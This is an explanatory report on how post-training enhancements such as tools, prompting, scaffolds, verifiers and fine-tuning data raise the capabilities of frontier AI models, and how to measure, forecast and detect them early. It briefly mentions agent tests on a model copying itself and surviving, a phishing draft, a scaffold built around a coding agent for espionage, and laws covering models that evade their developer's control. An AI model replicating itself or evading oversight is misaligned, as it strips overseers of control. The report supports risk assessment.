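# Early identification of dangerous post-training enhancements for frontier AI models

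## What post-training enhancements are and why early detection matters

A post-training enhancement is a technique that makes an AI model more capable after its initial training, without repeating that training. Examples include giving the model a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and running it inside a program that breaks a long job into pieces. Most of these techniques cost little, and many people can invent them. A model that its developer tested and judged safe in January may therefore be able to do more in June, even though the developer has changed nothing. Early identification means noticing the techniques that could make existing models dangerous while there is still time to respond.

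Developers build a general-purpose AI model in stages. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text, images or audio through it for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, until it has acquired broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with more selective material. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the use of the trained model, and inference compute is the computation it uses while answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages and finds that progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, after earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more training data.

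The model to which someone applies an enhancement is the base model. (Developers also use the phrase more narrowly, for the product of pre-training before any refinement.)

### Five families of enhancement

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts the known techniques into five families. It draws on other researchers' published results and includes no new experiments.

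The first type of enhancement is tool use. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could use the translation system.

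Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then reasons the same way before it answers. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, this helped a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than making the model nine times as large did.

A language model on its own takes in one string of text and puts out another, which makes it poorly suited to long tasks and to trial and error. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, has GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop. A later one, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), treats possible next moves as branches of a tree. The model tries a branch, tests its code,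 reflects on what failed and uses the outcome to pick the next branch. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 given only a handful of examples in its prompt.

Another family of enhancements generates many candidate solutions and chooses among them. This works best with a verifier, which is anything that reliably separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Cobbe and colleagues made an approximate verifier by having a model attempt 7,500 maths problems, then fine-tuning a copy of it to predict which attempts were right. At test time, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems but without a verifier.

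The last family of enhancements is better fine-tuning data. Standard software for cleaning up scientific papers often strips out the symbols that give a formula its meaning. Lewkowycz and colleagues kept those symbols and fine-tuned PaLM on 118 gigabytes of papers to produce Minerva. On the two hardest of four science and maths benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva outperformed the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

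Davidson and colleagues estimated what each technique cost in compute.

| Example | Family | One-time training, as a share of pre-training compute | Compute per answer, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS | Scaffolds | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier with 100 candidates | Choosing among solutions | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
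| Minerva | Fine-tuning data | about 10% | unchanged |

The families overlap, and people combine them. An AI agent usually uses prompts, tools and a scaffold together. Minerva improved further when it solved each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several techniques serve the same task, but they had too little data to test this. To compare techniques, they used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above five.

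### Why rules and release tests miss them

The compute for training GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million, by the estimate Davidson and colleagues used, so few organisations could push the frontier forward through pre-training. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost under 1% of pre-training, and sometimes under 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be less than $500,000 and less than $5,000. The extra inference compute matters even less to someone with a single harmful purpose, who can afford to pay 200 times the usual price for one answer when a company serving millions of users usually can't.

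These figures exclude labour, which can be considerable. One verifier in the survey depended on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those judgements would take more than a thousand hours.

The 1% figure also dates from 2023, and developers' own post-training now uses far more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. It dates the change to around September 2024, when researchers found ways of training models to reason that made much more post-training worthwhile. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its new model had taken more compute than pre-training the underlying model.

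So "under 1%" no longer describes what a leading company spends after pre-training, but it remains a fair guide to what an outsider needs for many enhancements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. This method, called distillation, requires a model that is already better, so it spreads advanced abilities more than it extends them.

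Regulators have mostly tied their rules to the size of the training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the provider. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared these regimes with the emerging British one and found no obligation in any of them that applies to inference. In its example, a capability takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can sample repeatedly or reason at length. The numbers are hypothetical, but the direction agrees with the results in the table.

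According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The total therefore captures compute-intensive post-training, but an enhancement that uses little compute hardly changes it, and a prompt or a scaffold adds nothing. In Europe, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model legally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on the scale of Toolformer's uses less than 1/300 of that amount.

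Lowering the thresholds would bring in a very large and varied group of developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, from a lone individual to a large corporation. Many of them lack the access or information to judge how their change has affected the model's risks. The original developer knows the model better but is unlikely to foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues add that modifications can increase risk unintentionally, as when a legitimate improvement turns out to be useful for causing harm.

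The other main protection is testing before release. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. A good test includes elicitation, which means using the available enhancements to draw out the model's full ability. But testers can only use enhancements that already exist, so Davidson and colleagues advised treating the result as a lower bound on what the model may later do. They also suggested a safety buffer, a margin that triggers protections before the model reaches the level judged dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends on how much future techniques will add, which nobody knows at the time of the test.

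If a developer serves the model from its own computers, it can still restrict access or add safeguards when an enhancement proves unexpectedly dangerous. It can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify it.

Davidson and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open policy questions, the first of which was "How can we quickly identify new and potentially dangerous post-training enhancements?" They offered no method for doing so.

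### Gains from compute, systems and assets

A more recent classification is based on the source of the extra capability. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. It divides these gains into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

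Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model answers, and it can make a small model perform as well as a larger one. An open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges its own candidate answers into better ones. This narrows the gap between proprietary models, which their owners can monitor, and open models, which nobody can monitor.

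Systems gain is the improvement that comes from what people build around or add to a model, such as tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Most such systems do not meaningfully advance the frontier, as Goemans and colleagues concede, but a few do. Google's Big Sleep, which links a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber espionage campaign. Once a scaffold's design is public, others can copy it freely, whereas a proprietary model's parameters remain protected by its owner's security.

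Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software vulnerabilities or a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. The size of this gain is hard to judge, and the 2023 survey covers nothing closely comparable. Goemans and colleagues cite that survey as evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Survey estimates that large deserve caution. Davidson and colleagues reached a figure of 1,700 for Minerva on one maths benchmark by extending a fitted line, and they warned that some estimates from that method looked implausibly high. Their direct comparison of models supports only "more than 67".

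These distinctions matter for detection because some enhancements are more likely to be made public than others. Researchers who find a better scaffold or a better way to use inference compute will often publish it, but a government that connects a model to secret data will not. Only a limited number of actors hold such assets.

### The base model as a limit

One objection is that the base model still limits what any enhancement can achieve, so regulators and developers lose little by concentrating on the model. Good evidence supports the premise. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agent designs on tasks relevant to a model copying itself and surviving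 on its own. The agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as searching a file system for a password, but none of the designs enabled that year's models to complete the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

Goemans and colleagues accept that frontier models may remain the most capable. But they argue that as widely accessible capabilities improve, more actors can achieve dangerous outcomes, even if the most capable system does not improve. They want other forms of governance to complement rules on models rather than replace them.

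The reply is persuasive up to a point, but the Qwen result concerns reasoning benchmarks, and parity there does not establish parity in planning an attack. OpenAI's models would be better evidence that post-training can greatly improve a fixed model, if SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* is right. It claims that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. But OpenAI used large reinforcement learning runs that few outsiders could pay for, so the claim does not show how much of this improvement a small group could have achieved.

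If, as the objection holds, an enhancement works only when the base model is good enough, then a technique that achieves nothing on this year's models may become powerful on next year's. Testers will need to retest dismissed techniques on new models.

### What counts as dangerous, and as early

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways an enhancement can be dangerous. It may make a model more capable in general, including at harmful tasks. For example, one of Kinniment's agents researched a person on the internet and drafted a personalised phishing email, though with several critical mistakes, using the same planning and browsing skills that benign tasks require. Or it may improve the model only in a narrow, harmful field. Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots and documentation, and the resulting agent could plan and run chemical syntheses from a single instruction. They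 demonstrated it with substances such as ibuprofen, but further work along those lines could become useful for making weapons.

A narrow technique from a harmless field also deserves attention if the same method would work in a dangerous one. For example, a verifier for maths problems is harmless, but developers could use much the same steps to train one on instructions for biological experiments.

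How severe the harm must be is a policy choice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes one legislature's threshold, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage, or could give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law also covers crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. Whether a technique pushes a model past such a threshold depends on both the model and the technique. Removing a model's safeguards is a separate problem because it exposes abilities the model already had.

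Early detection means finding a new technique within its warning time, the period between the first usable sign of it and its wide adoption. A usable sign is one that somebody could act on, such as a paper with enough detail to reproduce the method, a public code repository or an unexplained jump on a leaderboard. Popularity is a poor signal because it appears after adoption has begun. AutoGPT, for example, was already being adopted when it was the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in April 2023. Within the warning time, somebody has to find the technique and test it on existing models, and then developers or governments have to choose a response and carry it out. The first usable sign may be an attack if the inventors keep their method private, which the group behind the Claude Code campaign had good reason to do.

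## Measuring and forecasting how much an enhancement adds

When a new technique appears, somebody has to judge whether it adds enough to be worth testing on models already in use. Benchmark scores alone are a poor guide because benchmarks differ in units and difficulty. A gain of ten percentage points on a maths test may be a larger or smaller advance than the same gain on a general knowledge quiz, and some language benchmarks measure how well a model predicts the next word instead of how many questions it gets right. Developers also have to forecast gains, since the safety buffer they choose at release should cover what new techniques will add over the following year or two.

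### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues based their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on training compute because more of it produces more capable models fairly reliably. They calculated the gain in four steps:

1. Take a model that needed compute C to train, and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, that the same amount of training compute gives with the enhancement.
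3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

If a model with a calculator matches the test score of a plain model that took five times as much compute to train, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on that test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the same idea with a graph of capability against training compute. Better software moves the whole curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain.

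The definition assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and training data. It also applies to one family of models and one benchmark at a time. Even with a CEG of 5, the calculator is less useful overall than a fivefold increase in training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

The third step is the hardest because few researchers can afford to train a series of large models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues instead used published scores in two ways.

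One way to get a lower bound is to compare a small model that has the enhancement with a larger plain model from the same family. If the small model does better, the enhancement is worth at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, the verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues made a model of about 6 billion parameters outperform one of 175 billion. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the ratio of their training compute is the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put this at 26, which fits a smaller model of 6.7 billion parameters; the rounded sizes would give 29. The CEG is therefore greater than 26, and it could be much greater, because the small model might also have beaten a plain model larger than any that Cobbe and colleagues tested.

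When no such pair of models exists, a log-linear fit can give a point estimate. It assumes that each doubling of training compute adds the same number of percentage points. Davidson and colleagues applied it to a better way of training verifiers. An ordinary verifier learns only whether a solution reached the right final answer, so it also learns to approve bad reasoning that got there by luck. Lightman and colleagues had people check every step instead, which is called process-based feedback, and this raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 8 points. To convert those 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues looked at a larger model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute. Using ordinary verifiers, it scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. A 200-fold increase in compute was therefore worth 20 points, and 8 points were worth

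CEG ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The estimate grows exponentially with the measured improvement, so small errors in that measurement can change it substantially. The estimate would have been about 5 if process-based feedback had added 6 points and about 14 if it had added 10. It also describes the gain over an ordinary verifier, which already had a CEG above 26 compared with no verifier.

### The 2023 estimates

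Many of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 20, and those with larger gains tended to cost more. But the gain from any one technique varied greatly with the task.

| Technique | Among the smallest gains | Among the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | about 1 (translation) | more than 20 (facts, maths and dates) |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | almost none (two text datasets) | about 43 (Wikipedia text) |
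| Putting solved examples in the prompt | about 2 (two question-answering tests) | more than 26 (a mixed set of language tasks) |
| Chain of thought | about 1.2 (general knowledge) | more than 67 (a letter puzzle) |
| Minerva's fine-tuning data | about 5 (easier maths and science) | more than 67 (harder maths and science) |
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | none (many language benchmarks) | more than 3,900 (following instructions) |

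Some of the largest gains arose partly because the test closely matched the enhancement. InstructGPT's training rewarded it for answers that people preferred, which is also what the benchmark behind the figure of 3,900 measured. The retrieval system did best on text that closely resembled passages in its database.

The survey also includes an early case in which inference compute substituted for training compute. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, generates thousands of candidate programs and filters them with tests. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem outscored a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, although the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

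### How the measure can mislead

The largest estimate in the survey is 1,200,000, for Minerva on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems. The model attempts each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Taken literally, the estimate means that a model without this technique would need more than a million times the training compute to do as well.

The figure comes from a log-linear fit, so it depends as much on how the plain models improve with compute as on Minerva's performance. Suppose a technique adds 30 points on a benchmark where a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20. Its CEG is 10^(30/20), or about 32. On a benchmark where tenfold more compute adds only 5 points, the same improvement gives a CEG of 10^(30/5), or a million. A huge CEG can therefore mean the technique is excellent, or that extra training does little for that task. On the two easier benchmarks,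 the same version of Minerva had gains of only 6 and 12. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the straight line probably didn't describe how performance grows.

The method can also underestimate an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues made a second set of estimates for chain of thought, using models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On one set of maths questions, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought. The formula therefore gave a CEG of 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought had harmed the model, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. On the other seven datasets, the estimates fell between 1.2 and 2, far below the roughly 9 that the first set gave for several benchmarks. The tasks in the second set were mostly less mathematical. The first set also relied on the largest PaLM model, which was trained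 on too little data for its size and was therefore easier to beat.

Selection biases the published figures upward. Researchers have an incentive to test their techniques where they work best, and to include comparisons with larger models when these make the technique look good. The survey added slightly to this bias by generally keeping the highest estimate from all the suitable pairs of models on a benchmark. This makes sense for lower bounds, since the highest is the most informative, but it also favours lucky results.

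A CEG measured at one model size may not hold at another. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, so its CEG on a small model understates its gain on larger ones. The definition also becomes ambiguous, because CEG could mean how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one, or how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. The two are equal only if the gain stays constant as models grow.

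The most serious problem with using the CEG to assess dangerous capabilities is that it is undefined for agent tasks that require tools. A language model without tools can't open a web page or run a program, however long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ exists for such tasks. Many of the most worrying abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or copying a model to a new server, require these kinds of actions. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they reviewed, and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

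### An attempt to track the total

A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of an open-weight model wants to know how much all future enhancements will add to it. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of risk-assessment work at the organisation SaferAI. They wanted the trend for a fixed base model, because a public or stolen model keeps improving as people apply new techniques.

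They began with the CEGs from the 2023 survey, added some techniques, and scaled each figure down to represent an "average task". WebGPT, a model with a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. They judged that this gain would apply to about two-fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they counted it as 8. They then combined the techniques within each family, with a discount for overlap. Toolformer's tools partly duplicate a web browser, so they raised its gain of 7 to the power 0.3 before multiplying it by the existing total of 9 for tools, which gave a new total of about 16 (9 × 7^0.3).

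By October 2023 this gave totals of 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. To combine the families, Lifland and colleagues ranked them from largest to smallest and used the formula

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

The constant M describes how well techniques combine. At M = 1 the gains would multiply in full, and at M = 0 only the best family would count. They chose 0.6 by judgement, which gave about tenfold growth per year. They also reported the growth rate for other values of M that seemed defensible. Applying the formula to the five family totals gives the last column of this table.

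| M | Growth in total CEG per year | Total CEG in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 times | about 1,200 |
| 0.45 | about 6 times | about 5,700 |
| 0.6 | about 10 times | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | about 40 times | about 2.4 million |

A single guess therefore changes the total by a factor of 2,000. It would also change how long a safety buffer lasts. A buffer equal to a tenfold increase in training compute would cover about 20 months of new techniques at the slowest of these rates and less than eight months at the fastest.

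Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the growth rate too seriously. They found almost no published experiments on how techniques combine, and one of the few relevant results surprised them. They had thought of LATS, the tree-searching scaffold, as a replacement for ReAct, an older scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. On a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the two had gains of about 400 and 4 separately and about 1,850 together, slightly more than the product. These figures are weak evidence that gains fully multiply, because they come from a line fitted through only two models and the questions probably suit scaffolds unusually well. They are still a reason not to assume that new techniques merely replace old ones.

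The data were also limited because researchers had tested different techniques on different base models. Newer techniques often used more inference compute, which accounted for part of the apparent trend. Some models may also have a ceiling on what they can do, however they are enhanced. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to bring GPT-2, a small model from 2019, up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming. Davidson and colleagues had raised the same possibility and noted that knowing the ceiling would help policymakers predict how much more dangerous a model could become.

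They mainly recommended running experiments that keep the base model fixed and try many combinations of techniques on it, using benchmarks close to the dangerous capabilities of interest. They also advised future researchers to focus on raw performance instead of CEG, especially over long periods. This seems right, because a statement such as "this scaffold raises the success rate from 20% to 45% at ten times the cost" doesn't depend on a guess about a model that nobody has trained, though it is less convenient for comparing techniques.

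### The gain from reasoning models

CEG remains useful for rough comparisons. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) uses it to measure the biggest enhancement since the original survey. It estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first model to receive extensive training in step-by-step reasoning. It fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the bottom and top of the scale, instead of a straight line. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Across maths benchmarks and other pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

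Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Epoch AI could separate the two by comparing the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The longer thinking was expensive because it made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

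Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, but it helped a great deal with a set of competition maths problems. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps most where a computer can easily check the answer, because developers can then reward the model for being right. If so, attackers would gain more on tasks with a clear test of success, such as getting an exploit to run, than on tasks where success is hard to judge.

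The estimate appeared almost a year after o1. Epoch AI needed scores from enough models in one family to fit a curve, and it lacked the data to fit one for Qwen, DeepSeek, Grok or Gemini. A measure that takes this long to calculate can't provide early warning of a new technique, though it can help explain a trend.

### Predicting the gain on stronger models

The natural way to forecast what a new technique will do for next year's models is to test it on models of increasing size and extend the trend, but most open model families contain only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine models from many families.

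The researchers collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. These scores can put the models on a single scale, which training compute can't do because some developers use it more efficiently than others. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so principal component analysis, a statistical method, could reduce all the scores to three numbers per model that accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first number, which is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

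The method then relates these numbers to performance on a new task:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α.

Here E is the model's error rate on the task, S is its set of three ability scores, and β and α are constants fitted to the data. The function σ⁻¹ straightens an S-shaped curve into a line. Within a model family, S rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so Ruan and colleagues could also express each model's ability as the training compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it.

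The method fits one curve to models' scores without the enhancement and another to their scores with it. The vertical gap between the curves at any level of ability is the predicted improvement. The horizontal gap is, in effect, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at that level, so the curves can be used to estimate how the gain changes with scale, rather than only its size at a single point.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of school maths problems with two techniques. One was chain of thought, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The other was self-consistency, in which the model reasons through each problem five times and the most common answer is used. They fit the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and used those curves to predict the scores of 30 stronger models. The predictions were accurate, and better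 than predictions from model size or training compute. The benefit of chain of thought grew much faster with ability than that of self-consistency. The chain-of-thought benefit grew most with general knowledge and programming skills, and didn't necessarily grow with common sense.

Twelve carefully chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47. Ruan and colleagues published lists of suitable models for different budgets, including one in which no model exceeds 7 billion parameters. A small team could therefore test a new prompting technique on a dozen cheap open models and get a first estimate of how much it would add to frontier models. This is the most practical forecasting method discussed here for early identification.

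The method has been tested on only two techniques, though, both well known by 2024. Ruan and colleagues registered some predictions in advance. Their curves for four tasks, on which ability had seemed to emerge suddenly, held up on 20 models released later, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from much weaker models. That result shows that better models make better agents in a fixed set-up, but not that the method can predict how much a new scaffold will add.

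The method also works best when models differ mainly in their pre-training, and developers now do far more post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore ignores the details of post-training. It groups models with similar pre-training compute, estimates the performance that the best of them reach, and examines whether this upper boundary changes over time. If the boundary for a given amount of compute rises, developers have found ways to get more out of the same pre-training. Such a rise would be a reason to look for the technique responsible, but it wouldn't identify it.

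### Inference compute and scaffolds

Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for gains from inference compute, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for it, and less suitable for gains from scaffolds. Unlike a scaffold, inference compute is a quantity, so a tester can let a model make 10, 100 and then 1,000 attempts at a problem, plot the results, and extend the curve to a budget that only a well-funded attacker could afford. The forecast may fail if the curve flattens.

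Scaffolds differ in their tools, their prompts and how they divide up the work. No single number describes these differences, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The next important scaffold may also rest on an idea that nobody has tried.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four ways of organising a team of agents, across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, while keeping tools, prompts and compute the same. Teams improved performance by 80.8% on financial problems that split neatly into parts, and reduced it by 70.0% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. They helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. The structure of a task therefore gives some indication of how much a scaffold will add, but an average across tasks would be almost useless for predicting its effect on a particular one.

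It is also unclear whether scaffolds matter more or less as models improve. If their benefit shrinks, a safety buffer for them could shrink too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The experiment ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, in each of three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting; one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that wrote a full plan before carrying it out.

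On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold made a difference of 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, and between 4 and 13 points for the three flagship models, as predicted. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gap was as large as 28 points for Opus but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault interrupted, and it fell to 14 when Starace counted those runs as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that scaffold gains needn't shrink as models improve, but weaker evidence about the size of those gains.

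Other work also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters more for stronger models on some tasks. In the research tasks of *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold, while the stronger Opus 4.7's scores varied widely. Opus scored higher in a minimal scaffold than in elaborate ones such as Claude Code, so a scaffold's complexity does not show how much it adds. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues. As models improved, a better scaffold helped less with repairing reported bugs and more with open-ended programming.

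Several recent studies find that scaffolds hardly matter at all:

- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on 36 long AI research tasks in three different scaffolds. For each model, the best result from three attempts varied by no more than 0.035 between scaffolds, although average results varied somewhat more.
- In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), changing the model moved the average score by up to 12.7 points on 65 tasks that involve making software faster. Changing the scaffold moved it by about 3 points at most, which was not statistically significant.
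- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that, in the organisation's earlier tests, these two commercial coding scaffolds were probably no better than its own simpler ones at extending the length of task a model can complete.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a set of software bugs in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 fixed 46% in the first scaffold and 12% in the second.

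The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. The higher scores on that leaderboard came from SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and the lower ones from a generalist scaffold. The studies that found small differences mostly compared mature coding tools with one another. An inventor can therefore report a large gain over a weak scaffold without improving on what attackers can already download. The useful comparison is with the best public scaffold for the same kind of task, using the same model and budget.

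The number of tokens an enhancement uses deserves as much attention as its success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* finds that scaffolds differ by at most 8 percentage points in the share of tasks they solve, but by up to 40-fold in the tokens they use per solved task. A scaffold that solves the same problems with a fortieth of the tokens would barely stand out on a leaderboard of success rates, but it could be a major advance for someone with a fixed budget and many targets.

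### A forecast that can be checked

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) accounts for enhancements explicitly, and its predictions for January 2026 can now be compared with results. It predicts scores at two levels of elicitation. The low level uses one simple scaffold, and the high level uses the best efforts on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, the forecast was 54% at the low level and 87% at the high level. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it was 55% and 66%. The forecasts didn't allow for a large increase in inference compute.

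Actual results on SWE-bench Verified differed from the forecasts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 76.8% in a deliberately minimal scaffold. Developers' own scaffolds typically added another 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models, and about 7 for versions of GPT-5, which reached 80.0%. The comparison is inexact because the forecasters used a different simple scaffold, but their forecast was somewhat too high for the best systems and far too low for a simple scaffold. The gap between the two was less than 10 points, compared with the 33 they expected.

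The most likely explanation is that developers trained their models to do much of what scaffolds used to do. That would have made the forecast gap wrong even if the technique behind it had worked as expected. It also affects how to set a safety buffer. A large gap between simple and expert elicitation in one year doesn't mean the next model will need an equally large buffer. Nor does a small gap on bug fixing show that the buffer can be small for a cyberattack or a laboratory protocol. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to track the difference between base models and their enhanced versions as a leading indicator of risk. For this to work, researchers would have to measure the difference on the dangerous tasks themselves, and repeat the measurement for each new generation of models.

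## Finding new techniques in research papers, code and leaderboards

The techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues all came from published work, so anyone who read enough could have found them. Public monitoring makes that reading routine. The monitor collects new papers, code and posts, discards whatever doesn't make an existing model more capable, ranks the rest by how dangerous it could become, and passes a shortlist to testers.

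The main obstacle is volume, which is large even for one contest on one family of tests. The ARC Prize foundation runs a yearly contest built on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests for AI. The contest's research track drew 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), then 708 in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

### Who watches public sources

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep evaluating models after release and to repeat their tests when a new technique appears. They suggest looking for new techniques on leaderboards for AI agents, such as GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, and on X, Reddit, GitHub and arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. A developer that spotted a new way to boost dangerous capabilities could adjust its precautions.

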